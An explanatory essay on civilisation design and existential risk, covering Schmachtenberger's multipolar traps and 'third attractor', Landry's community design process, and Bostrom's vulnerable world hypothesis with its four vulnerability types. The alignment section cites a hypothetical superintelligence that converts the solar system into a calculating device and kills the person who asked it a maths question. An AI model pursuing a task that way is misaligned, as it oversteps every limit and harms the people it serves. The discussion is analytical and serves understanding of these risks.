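# Civilisation Design and Existential Risk: The Arguments and Their Bearing on AI Safety

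## What civilisation design means and why it is tied to existential risk

Civilisation design is the deliberate choice of the institutions, incentives, infrastructure and culture by which large societies live together and make decisions. Its advocates connect it to humanity's survival by claiming that the same invention can be survivable under one set of institutions and fatal under another. For example, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) observed in *Existential Risks* that engineers could confine nuclear technology to power reactors, which have no chance of destroying the planet. In practice, states also used it to build weapons, then raced each other to build more, and large arsenals on hair-trigger alert created a standing risk of accidental war. The physics is the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes from who competes with whom and whether anyone can stop them.

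Hardly anybody disputes that institutions affect how dangerous a technology turns out to be. The social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger and the philosopher Forrest Landry, who comes from software engineering, defend a stronger, contested claim. They argue that institutions matter more than any single technology, and that people who want to prevent a global catastrophe should therefore work on institutions first.

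### The terms

Bostrom's paper supplied the standard definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm has to be both global and terminal, meaning that humanity never recovers. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable in this sense. By the same reasoning, a worldwide tyranny that never ended would be an existential catastrophe however few people it killed, which should concern anyone who proposes to redesign a civilisation.

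Some critics reject the definition. *Calamity Theory*, in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, objects that Bostrom sets the threshold needlessly high, so that mass suffering on a planetary scale falls into a lesser class. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that a definition based on lost potential rests on utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions that most people do not share. (Transhumanists want to use technology to take humans beyond their biological limits.) Writers also differ in how severe a disaster they have in mind, so two who both call disaster likely may be forecasting quite different events. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom used a much lower threshold, "civilizational devastation", which, as quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. Schmachtenberger tends to discuss catastrophic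 and existential risks together.

Landry gives the fullest account of civilisation design, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 189*. He splits the word "civilisation" into civility and city. Cities need food, water, power, shelter and transport. Civility means that people would rather talk than fight, and it needs ways of communicating and managing conflict. Designing a civilisation means attending to both together, over hundreds or thousands of years. Big Think's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, a short profile, emphasises new mental capacities for "sense-making and choice-making". Landry wants a process as quick as planning from the top and as well fitted to circumstances as growth from below, though such a process is hard to describe. Neither he nor Schmachtenberger has a master plan in mind.

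A multipolar trap is a situation in which each competitor gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off if everyone does it. Overfishing is a common example. If ten boats share a bay, an extra day at sea might earn a boat $100 but thin the stock enough to cost the fleet $200 in later catches, or $20 a boat. Each owner gains $80 by going, whatever the others do, but if all ten go, each earns $100 and loses $200. None of the owners is stupid or malicious, and explaining the arithmetic to them wouldn't change their behaviour because they already have it right. An enforced quota would help, without any change to the boats.

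Bostrom described the same structure between armed states. In what he called arms race instability, each state's best move is to build more weapons whatever its rivals do. He added that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it. Markets may also supply too little existential risk reduction, because it benefits everyone, including those who contributed nothing to it.

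AI alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives a famous example of failure, in which someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, describes a more ambitious goal, a superintelligence whose values match those of humanity. A system can meet the first goal without meeting the second. Ten fishing boats with perfectly obedient autopilots would empty a bay as fast as ten boats with human crews, because their owners would still be competing for the same fish.

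### The argument in four steps

Different authors dress the case for civilisation design differently, but it has a common skeleton:

1. Technology multiplies the effect of choices.
2. Present institutions reward some choices that endanger everyone.
3. Handling dangers one at a time leaves their source in place.
4. So the institutions must change.

The claim about technology is the most secure. Schmachtenberger, Jordan Greenhall (now Jordan Hall) and Landry laid out a version of the whole argument on a panel in Encinitas, California. Schmachtenberger began with spears, which killed only some enemies, and axes, which ruined only some ecosystems. Missiles and industrial extraction have no such limit, he argued, so everyone loses contests that one side used to win. In his 2019 talk *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, the philosopher Toby Ord likewise said that humanity has gained the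 power to destroy itself without yet gaining the wisdom not to. But technology also gives people more ways to protect themselves, so the danger grows only if attack outpaces defence, and that has to be shown case by case. Bostrom argued that self-replicating nanorobots would be easier to build than a global defence against them. He also cited a mousepox virus that Australian researchers had accidentally made, which killed half of even the vaccinated mice.

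Schmachtenberger told the Encinitas audience that "you cannot prevent harm that you are incenting". Taken literally, this is too strong, since police prevent a good deal of theft even though theft is profitable. A more careful version would say that suppressing a profitable harm takes constant effort and sometimes fails. Societies can survive occasional failures to prevent theft, but Bostrom argues that nobody gets to learn from an existential catastrophe, so trial and error, the ordinary way of improving institutions, does not work for existential risks.

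The weakest link, to my reader's eye as much as to a specialist's, is probably the idea of a shared source.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7 — Daniel Schmachtenberger*, Schmachtenberger says that the many possible catastrophes all result from "underlying common generator functions", patterns that keep producing new dangers. The disaster-law scholars Liu, Lauta and Maas, quoted by Beard and Torres, offer some support. They say that preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war would be a hollow achievement if social strife or ecological collapse wiped out humanity a few decades later. But this shows only that there are several dangers, not that they share an origin. Human competition doesn't cause asteroid impacts, and Bostrom's 2019 paper includes a type of vulnerability that comes from simple ignorance, in which researchers discover something lethal with no warning. The narrower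 claim that rivalry is behind many human-made dangers is much easier to defend.

Schmachtenberger's website, Civilization Emerging, calls the present systems of economics, law, governance and education "fundamentally inadequate" and concludes that they must undergo a phase shift, a jump to a different kind of order. Even if the diagnosis is correct, this conclusion follows only if a better arrangement exists, people can reach it, and the transition is less dangerous than keeping the present systems. Schmachtenberger acknowledged this gap in Encinitas, where he said at the outset that the speakers did not see themselves as having solutions.

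### Where the main positions part

Schmachtenberger and Landry accept all four steps and take the last to mean that culture, economics and decision-making all have to change. Bostrom accepts the step about technology and alters the rest. In his 2019 paper he argued that a world with little preventive policing, little global governance and widely varied motives will eventually meet a technology that devastates it by default. Because motives vary, some people would cause mass destruction even without a reward, and better incentives would not deter them. His remedy is therefore a greater capacity to stop people, which is a much narrower change than a new culture. Beard and Torres complain that he still considers hazards one at a time, since he labels each vulnerability with an imagined technology.

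Supporters of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, can agree that technology multiplies harm and that incentives are bad. But they disagree that work on particular technologies is futile, because a defence that arrives before the weapon may be enough. Opponents of civilisation design can accept most of the diagnosis and still reject the conclusion that we should design a civilisation, because they think nobody has the knowledge, or deserves the power, to do it.

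People who put AI alignment first think that solving it might also help with other problems. Beard and Torres report that researchers have listed an aligned superintelligence among the "existential hopes", events that would greatly improve humanity's prospects. Landry, by contrast, argues that no arrangement can keep general AI safe. If he is right, the claim that institutions decide whether an invention is survivable is false for general AI, and the only useful thing institutions could do is prevent people from building it.

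### How the idea took shape

People could only think of designing a society for survival once they believed that humanity might not survive, and that belief is surprisingly recent. Thomas Moynihan traces it in his book *X-Risk*, which describes how Aristotle assumed that people had already made every possible discovery. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* explains the distinction central to his history: a religious apocalypse happens for a reason and usually leads to some further life, while extinction has no author or meaning and the universe carries on without us. As long as thinkers supposed that God or nature guaranteed whatever was valuable, they had no reason to think human institutions could put it at risk. Fossils of vanished species, the theory of evolution and the mathematics of probability gradually undid that confidence. By the early nineteenth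 century, Lord Byron was wondering whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet.

Nuclear weapons made the question urgent. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and created its Doomsday Clock two years later. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others issued their manifesto on hydrogen bombs in 1955. Einstein held that humanity could be safe only if a supranational organisation had sole authority to possess such weapons. Many other scientists instead studied single chains of cause and effect, such as how nuclear war would burn cities, send soot into the stratosphere and lead to famine. The Club of Rome's report *The Limits to Growth* (1972) took a wider view and modelled population, consumption, pollution and technology together. Today's disagreement over whether to treat dangers singly or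 as a system is thus at least half a century old.

Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, and divide its history since into three overlapping waves. Transhumanism and the hope of a vast future inspired the early work, which sorted risks by cause, such as asteroids, engineered viruses and badly programmed superintelligence. Effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible with limited resources, brought money and people to the field from about 2009. Most of its members favoured targeted projects such as AI safety, but the philosopher Nick Beckstead also allowed for "broad" strategies, including better education and better political systems. The third wave, the part of the academic field closest to civilisation design, came from researchers in disaster studies and the environmental sciences. They ask why societies are vulnerable,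 reasoning that a small shock can bring down a fragile system.

Schmachtenberger, Landry and Hall developed their own version in the 2010s, largely through talks and podcasts. The Encinitas panel took place after the American election of 2016, which Hall credited with waking people up. He also repeated a prediction that the oceans would be dead within seven years, and called it quite likely. The prediction was wrong, which is a reason for caution about the group's sense of timing but does not affect the argument about incentives. By February 2019 Marko (2019) was recommending a podcast on generator functions to an online discussion group, and Bostrom published his paper on the vulnerable world the same year. The two lines of work did not merge. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective* asked why the movement was ignoring Schmachtenberger.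 One commenter admitted to being sceptical without being informed and suggested that somebody write a proper review.

OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-4 in March 2023 shifted the discussion towards AI. Landry recorded a conversation on AI risk with the podcaster Jim Rutt that day and a second one, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, 17 days later. Soon after, they tried to connect the subjects in an episode on civilisation design. In May, in organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), Schmachtenberger and the podcaster Nate Hagens discussed AI as something that adds to the other global risks and accelerates all of them. People outside the original group have since taken up the theme. Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), an interview with Kristian Rönn, treats both climate change and the AI arms race as products of competitive pressure.

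## Schmachtenberger and Landry: replacing the structures that produce catastrophic risk

Schmachtenberger and Landry think that most attempts to make the world safer treat symptoms. Schmachtenberger uses the word "metacrisis" for the underlying condition, in which the world's problems are so entangled, and so alike in their causes, that people who tackle one alone often make another worse. *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast Your Undivided Attention, gives the example of elephant poaching. If rangers stop poachers from killing elephants but nobody deals with the hunger that drives them to poach, the poachers may turn to a species even closer to extinction. Schmachtenberger therefore wants to replace the "generator functions", the shared patterns that produce the dangers.

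### Competition multiplied by technology

In Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, Schmachtenberger states the first pattern: "Rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology self terminate." Exponential technology is technology that people use to make better technology, so their power compounds.

Schmachtenberger begins his argument with lions and gazelles. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, he explained that lions don't wipe out gazelles because both species mutate at similar rates. A slightly faster lion catches the slower gazelles, which leaves the faster ones to breed. Toolmaking broke this balance, a point he credits to Landry. A person who understands why a sharp stone cuts can make a sharper one immediately, while the prey has to wait for its genes to change. Schmachtenberger compares humans to a lion that suddenly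 becomes a thousand times faster, eats every gazelle and then starves.

People don't keep an advantage over one another for long. When one group develops a new weapon or a cheaper way of extracting a resource, its rivals copy it and improve on it, so everyone's power rises. Because they use that power to win at the expense of outsiders or the shared environment, the harm rises too, while the world stays the same size.

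His plainest example is water pollution, a multipolar trap like the overfished bay. A company that dumps its waste saves the cost of treating it, so its competitors start dumping as well, and eventually the fish die. In the past people could recover, perhaps by selling water purifiers. He argues that with many more people and far more powerful tools, such competition may now do too much damage to recover from.

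However, the step from more power to more harm assumes that the harm people do with each unit of power won't fall fast enough to offset the growth in power. If power doubles every ten years and the harm per unit halves, total harm stays level. Schmachtenberger's best reason for expecting a slower fall is the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource because new uses become profitable. He says a 20 per cent gain in energy efficiency doesn't cut energy use by 20 per cent and may even raise it. This is a real obstacle, but its size varies between technologies, and he doesn't estimate it.

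The word "rivalrous" also causes a problem, because he applies it to any group that gets ahead in a way that can leave outsiders worse off. This includes a baker whose cheaper bread closes the shop next door, even though the town eats better. He also relies on some of the benefits of competition when he predicts that China's system of tight control will fail because markets innovate better than central planners. His answer is that people can strive without a single scale on which to beat each other. Nobody can sensibly rank Salvador Dalí against M. C. Escher, so each can enjoy the other's success. This works for art but less well for bread or vaccines, where people do want the cheaper loaf and the more effective dose.

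One can still defend the narrower claim that competition is dangerous when competitors can shift the harm onto others and nobody can undo it. That claim covers arms races and overfishing, but it is not a reason to stop bakers from competing.

### Building that wears out its own foundations

The second generator function depends on a distinction between complex and complicated systems. A complex system, in Schmachtenberger's sense, organises and repairs itself, as a forest does when it grows back after a fire. A complicated system, such as a house, may have thousands of parts but needs someone to repair it. People turn trees into houses, and on a large enough scale this replaces systems that repair themselves with systems that can't. The built world still needs the living one for food, water and air. It also takes materials without returning them, so resources run out and waste accumulates.

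Synthetic fertiliser shows how this happens. It is the main case study in *Development in Progress* (2024), an essay from the Consilience Project, which Schmachtenberger helped to found. The essay's first part, *Seeing the Bigger Picture*, explains that the Haber-Bosch process gave farmers much larger harvests by using natural gas to make nitrogen fertiliser. Some of the nitrogen runs off into rivers and feeds algae, which use up the oxygen and leave dead zones where sea life cannot survive. Intensive farming also strips the soil of the organic matter that holds water and nutrients. Farmers come to depend on a supply chain instead of soil that renewed itself, and when Covid-19 interrupted the supply of fertiliser, some regions suffered major crop failures.

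The essay accepts that Haber-Bosch largely freed people from famine, and calls this good. Its example does show a new kind of fragility, but complicated systems also remove old kinds. A region with ships and grain markets can survive a failed harvest that would once have starved it. Whether a society becomes more fragile overall depends on which effect is larger, and even a long list of side effects cannot show that.

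### Whether the list is complete

Schmachtenberger's website presents these two functions as the source of all existential and catastrophic risks that humans cause, but his list differs elsewhere. He told Rutt that there was a third function, that breaking things is easier than building them and that people who solve a narrowly defined problem tend to create a wider one. On Your Undivided Attention, the third function was exponential technology, which the website includes in the first. He also told Rutt that three functions could be proved to cover every risk, but that the proof would take longer than they had. Such a proof would need to start from a fixed list, and his list varies between these sources.

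Two functions alone leave obvious gaps. If a single world laboratory with no competitors accidentally released a lethal virus, the cause would not be rivalry, worn-out soil or fragile infrastructure. The function about breaking things covers this case. Schmachtenberger supports this function by saying that checking an invention for side effects is "NP hard", a term from computer science for problems that no known method solves quickly in general. He doesn't define the problem precisely enough for this to be a theorem, but the rough point is sound. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. He could confirm this by testing an engine, but that test could not reveal how lead would affect a generation of children.

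A theory about winning also poorly explains someone who simply wants to kill as many people as possible. One could define "rivalry" broadly enough to include him, but if the term covers every case, the theory no longer predicts anything.

### Causation without a theory of choice

He thinks an imbalance between two kinds of knowledge underlies both generator functions. Science gives people a solid theory of causation, which they can use to predict the results of their actions, and technology turns that knowledge into power. They have no equally well-grounded theory of choice, by which he means ethics, to guide their use of that power. They fall back on game theory, the mathematics of choosing well when the result depends on what others choose, and acting on it drives both functions.

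Game theory takes the players' preferences as given, and those preferences need not be selfish. In the earlier example of ten fishing boats, an extra day at sea earned its owner $100 and cost each of the ten boats $20, so a selfish owner gained $80. If the owner instead counts every dollar the other nine lose as a loss of *w* dollars to himself, the day is worth 100 − 20 − 180*w* dollars to him, which is negative once *w* is more than 4/9. So an owner who cares about his neighbours a little less than half as much as about himself will stay in port, even without a quota or a coastguard.

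This is the strongest argument for working on ethics and culture. But an owner who cares about nobody still gains his $80, and has more fish to himself if the others stay at home. Better technology makes this worse, because a single indifferent owner could then empty the whole bay with one boat. A better theory of choice would therefore also need a way of dealing with people who ignore it.

### Why not repair the present system?

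Rutt proposed instead to keep markets and democracy, get money out of politics, and charge people for the damage they do. He suggested a carbon tax that rises from $50 to $200 a ton over 15 years, and a 200 per cent tax on advertising. Schmachtenberger called this "formally impossible". He argued that markets cannot get out of multipolar traps by themselves, so people create governments with the power to punish. But politicians and officials live in the same economy as everybody else. Companies that a law would hurt can fund the campaigns of politicians who promise to repeal it, and they usually have more money than the law's supporters. Between countries, no authority is strong enough to make a nuclear power obey. Rutt proposed a tariff on goods from countries without a carbon tax. Schmachtenberger replied that Brazil or Russia could keep buying from China, and that voters in the taxing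 countries would see themselves falling behind and demand an end to the tax.

All this shows that reform is difficult and may not last, but not that it is impossible. The Consilience Project itself provides a counterexample, leaded petrol. American cars released more than 200 million pounds of lead in 1979, and the last country to ban leaded petrol for ordinary cars did so in 2021. A hundred years is a terrible response time, and useless against anything that could kill everyone, but rival countries did all eventually ban a profitable poison without first changing their economic systems.

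The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025), which also uses the metacrisis framework, gives the fullest defence of the pessimistic view. It claims that there is no historical precedent for an adequate strategy, and that the best existing practices are "themselves primary causes of the metacrisis". It reports that ocean dead zones increased from 10 in 1960 to more than 500 despite the environmental movement, and that over a trillion dollars of climate funding a year has barely slowed the growth of fossil fuel use. Its most convincing example is arms control. It argues that when Cold War agreements addressed the number of warheads, the superpowers competed over missiles instead, and the world ended up with more possible launch sites and less time to respond.

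Much of their other evidence compares a total today with the same total decades ago, but it should be compared with what would have happened without the effort. One of their charts shows the number of people worldwide who have cancer. That number rises when the population grows, when people live longer and when treatment keeps patients alive, so the increase may partly reflect success. They also mention the campaigns against leaded petrol and CFCs, but they judge the movement by total pollution, so success against any one chemical hardly counts.

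*Development in Progress* is more modest and more practical. It counts a change as progress only if people identify its side effects and take responsibility for them "as far as reasonably possible". In social media, for example, companies could owe a legal duty to their users instead of their shareholders, and their algorithms could promote posts that people on opposing political sides both like. A company could build such an algorithm and measure whether its users became less hostile to each other.

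But a company that did so alone would probably lose attention to competitors that kept provoking people, and the Consilience Project blames this sort of race for the platforms' present design. Someone would have to impose the change on all the companies, which is the kind of regulation Schmachtenberger told Rutt could not work. Either he was wrong to rule it out so completely, or this proposal fails for the reasons he gave.

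### Collapse, control and the third attractor

In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many different starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022) introduces Schmachtenberger's use of the idea by observing that technology is multiplying people's power to create as well as to destroy. He thinks civilisation is heading towards one of two bad states. The first is collapse, in which dangerous technologies spread, governments fail to check them and one breakdown sets off another. The second is central control, in which a state prevents disaster by watching and restraining everybody.

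In Schmachtenberger's view, trying to prevent catastrophe leads to oppressive control, and trying to escape that control leads back to catastrophe. The writer Benjamin Life summarises the first half of this view in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* as "Flee the chaos and you build the cage." Suppose somebody builds a pandemic weapon and connects it to a dead man's switch, so that killing him would release it. The police can no longer threaten him. They have to stop such a person before he builds anything, and since they don't know who he is, they have to watch everyone. People who fear a state with that much power will try to weaken it, and if they succeed, nobody is left to stop the next weapon.

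The argument that the threat of collapse leads to control is convincing for weapons that one person can make in private. It is less convincing for weapons that need large, visible factories, because inspectors can visit a uranium plant without reading everyone's messages.

Schmachtenberger also claims that central control eventually collapses by itself. Hierarchies attract people who enjoy power and are good at taking it from others, and a ruler has to satisfy his lieutenants before he can think about the public. A state that supervises everything will also innovate too slowly to adapt. But slow innovation is mostly a problem for a state that has rivals. A world government would have none, and might need only to keep up with changes in nature. It could stagnate for a very long time, which may be a greater danger than collapse, since a permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe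 under Bostrom's definition.

The third attractor is a stable future that is neither of these. On Your Undivided Attention, Schmachtenberger said that it would have to be the people themselves, thoroughly educated and helped by humane technology. Otherwise he describes it mostly through the conditions it must meet. Taken from his website and interviews, they are roughly these:

- **Nobody gets ahead by harming others.** He wants arrangements that are "anti-rivalrous", meaning that one person's gain makes other people better off. Leaving them unaffected isn't enough.
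- **People share access to things in place of owning them.** Shoppers don't each bring their own trolley, because the shop has enough for its busiest hour. He estimates that shared transport would need about a twentieth of today's vehicles. He knows of no way to meet his conditions while private property exists.
- **Materials circulate.** Producers use up nothing that cannot be replaced and let no waste accumulate, and the economy does not have to keep growing.
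- **Everyone can see what everyone else's actions do.** People then cannot profit by hiding damage, hoarding information or lying.
- **Neighbours notice when somebody is becoming dangerous.** They watch each other as people in a village do, and try to look after the person.
- **Groups find out what everybody needs before anyone proposes a plan.** In an interview with the podcast Future Thinkers, he described a town split between people who want a bridge and people who want to save the owls. A vote produces winners and losers. A better process might reveal that all the traffic is for one company, which could move its headquarters across the river.
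- **Nobody can turn the system into a weapon.** Outsiders should see that life inside is better and copy it.

These conditions are useful for rejecting designs, since any scheme that still rewards lying fails, but they don't include a method for building one that passes. Schmachtenberger admitted to Rutt that the new system "has never been adequately specified". He also said he believed there was a way to remove every incentive to mislead people, but didn't explain it. The name hasn't become more precise with use. What Is Emerging's *Co-Creating the Third Attractor* (2025) quotes a supporter, Daniela Bomatter, who places it among many similar visions, including the Noosphere, Metamodern Society and Game B. Rutt says Game B, an earlier project of his, failed because its members couldn't see a reasonable way to get from the present system to the one they wanted.

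The village is the condition that comes closest to a mechanism. Schmachtenberger thinks lying and cheating bring no advantage in a tribe of up to perhaps 150 people, because everybody knows everybody. Eight billion people would make about 53 million such groups. If each group overlooked a dangerous person only once in a million years, the world would still miss about 53 of them a year. Most would lack the skill or the means to do much damage, but his argument depends on technology soon supplying the means. Rutt said that anthropologists find some sociopaths in practically every society, and that any design has to include defences against them. Schmachtenberger accepted the need for such defences, though he thinks much of what people call human nature is a product of the systems they grow up in.

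He plans to get there by having a fairly small number of people build a complete new society, which others then join because it works better. He knows that warlike cultures have destroyed peaceful ones throughout history, but he hopes this society would be safe because it would make itself useful to its neighbours, and because its main advantage, better cooperation, cannot be used as a weapon without changing whoever adopts it. That last claim is doubtful. An army consists of people who cooperate closely to defeat somebody else, and a group could follow all the new rules internally while preying on outsiders.

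### Landry's version

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Forrest Landry on Civilization Design*, Landry describes humans as a predatory species and technology as toxic. He says he spent several years trying and failing to prove that nobody could make a lasting civilisation out of them. He then tried to prove that a solution exists, and says he succeeded, though the proof didn't identify the solution. He doesn't set out the proof in the interview, so listeners can't check it there.

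Unlike Schmachtenberger, he treats human nature as fixed. He expects people to keep competing for survival, sex and status, and wants them to become conscious of these drives so that they have more freedom in how they respond. He also thinks competition should be balanced with cooperation, which avoids the difficulty about the bakers.

Landry thinks of the two halves of a civilisation, city and civility, as toolkits for living together and for communicating. He credits the present toolkits with raising the standard of living in most of the world, but thinks they are poorly suited to problems such as global warming and pollution. If the right tools don't exist, people have to build them, and may first have to build the tools needed to do so.

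Landry wants a civilisation that could last for the next thousand years. Rutt observed that most institutions look about three years ahead, and Landry agreed that nobody can predict what will happen over a thousand years. But he thinks people can identify the conditions that any lasting city must meet. It needs an energy balance, because people leave if fuel and food stop arriving. It needs an ecological balance, because farms that exhaust their soil turn into a dust bowl. It also needs a social balance, which he describes more vaguely. He calls the three together necessary and sufficient. They do seem necessary, but they can't be sufficient unless "social balance" includes everything else, because a city in perfect balance with its farms and fuel could still die in an epidemic.

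Meanwhile, he argues, people need to make better choices than before, because technology speeds up change and mistakes now spread further and are harder to reverse. But there is also reason for hope, since people understand far more about psychology and societies than they did fifty years ago, and technology can help large groups think together.

This is why ethics matters so much to him. He defines it as the study of how to make good choices, and calls his own approach value ethics. He says that before anyone can apply moral rules or calculate the greatest benefit, somebody has to decide what the rules should protect or what the calculation should count. His starting point is that whatever increases the health and vitality of people, communities and the natural world is good. A good choice also leaves good choices for later, just as a pool player tries to pot the ball and leave the cue ball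 well placed for the next shot.

By that standard, synthetic fertiliser solved the immediate problem but left people in an awkward position afterwards. The comparison is helpful because it draws attention to the options that people leave their successors. But neither it nor Landry's deeper foundation for ethics, "the integrity of the relationship between the subjective and the objective", helps to decide how much hunger today a better position for the next century would justify.

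When asked what sympathisers should do, Landry said they should begin with communities. He says human relationships involve transactions, power and care, and that nearly all existing institutions are tools for the first two, whereas a real community rests mainly on care. Its members would first learn to talk so that each person can speak, be understood and know that the others have understood. Small groups would then work out what they value and agree on a picture of a good future. Finally, they would choose a strategy and check that it serves those values before carrying it out. He describes this as a design process and contrasts it with voting.

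This is the easiest of Landry and Schmachtenberger's proposals to test. A few hundred people could try it and compare their decisions with those of a similar town that votes. Scaling it up would be harder. Landry says a choice affecting a thousand people should draw on a thousand people's worth of wisdom, and a choice with consequences five or six generations from now should somehow take those generations into account. By the same rule, decisions about weapons or pathogens that could kill anyone on Earth would have to involve nearly everyone on Earth, and he doesn't explain how small groups would combine to do that. Time is also short, because the method depends on what parents teach their children to value, and Landry thinks the relevant period for some existential risks is only decades.

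## Bostrom: a world that technology can devastate by default

Landry hopes that communities can teach people to choose well, but Bostrom worries more about the few people such teaching would fail to reach. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he supposes that technology might one day let a handful of people, or a pair of frightened governments, devastate civilisation, and he works out what capabilities a society would need to survive that.

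### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can draw balls but can't put them back. It hasn't drawn a black one yet, and he attributes this to luck, since nobody has been especially careful.

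Loosely stated, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact version is conditional. If technology continues to develop, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
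2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, particularly when states believe their vital security is at stake.
3. People and states have the wide range of motives that one would expect of humans. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's eight billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom set this threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies. He thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept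 much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

Even if the hypothesis is true, people could avoid devastation by leaving the default condition or inventing a defence. Bostrom calls its truth an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, explains that the question is hard to settle because it concerns every technology anyone could ever invent, and nobody can survey those in advance. He imagines a planet with magnesium sands and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Its inhabitants would hardly know fire, since carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen. Once chemists there learned to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one fire might consume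 everything. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, and the planet shows only that a vulnerable world is conceivable. Still, its inhabitants would have felt safe until they understood the chemistry. On Earth, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis the Friendly World Hypothesis, and complains that many technologists assume it without argument. That is fair, but Bostrom's hypothesis is also weak because its wording is "at some point", so a thousand safe years wouldn't refute it. A government deciding what to do this decade needs to know how likely a black ball is in that time, and the hypothesis doesn't give a probability.

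### Easy nukes

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

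Szilard would want to keep this secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, however, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he and Einstein convinced President Roosevelt to close the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason, some would guess correctly, and scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. The government could then confiscate glass and batteries, and the public might support this after nuclear explosions had destroyed a few cities. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities, live without electricity and face execution on the spot for owning banned materials. In his pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

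The story shows well how each ordinary safeguard could fail, but Bostrom chose its details so that all of them would. Real weapons of mass destruction have so far needed something scarce, such as enriched uranium or years of laboratory experience, and governments can control scarce things. Bostrom worries that the next such weapon might not need anything scarce.

### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to create such a vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen in that year that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. The Japanese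 cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had instead been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have survived fairly well, and each side might have attacked for fear that the other was about to.

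In Type-2b, "worse global warming", a great many actors each do slight damage and have a reason to continue, though none could devastate the world alone. The climate might have been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that ordinary driving and farming led to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.

A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that nobody foresaw. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. Nine years later American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, and predicted a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom says it was lucky that the mistake was in the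 Castle Bravo calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

Bostrom doesn't think an ignited atmosphere would be a clean example, though. If physicists had known of a 1 per cent chance of it, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would do so first, which would make it a race, as in Type-2a. In a true Type-0 case, even perfectly coordinated people would mistakenly proceed. His cleaner example is a particle physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into "strange matter". Physicists consider the chance negligible, and he thinks that if it did happen, a hidden flaw in their analysis would be a much more likely cause than bad luck.

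Bostrom's typology fills a gap in Schmachtenberger's list. His first generator function covers types 2a and 2b, which are multipolar traps. The lone killer and the honest mistake don't fit Schmachtenberger's two main functions well, and Bostrom gives each its own type.

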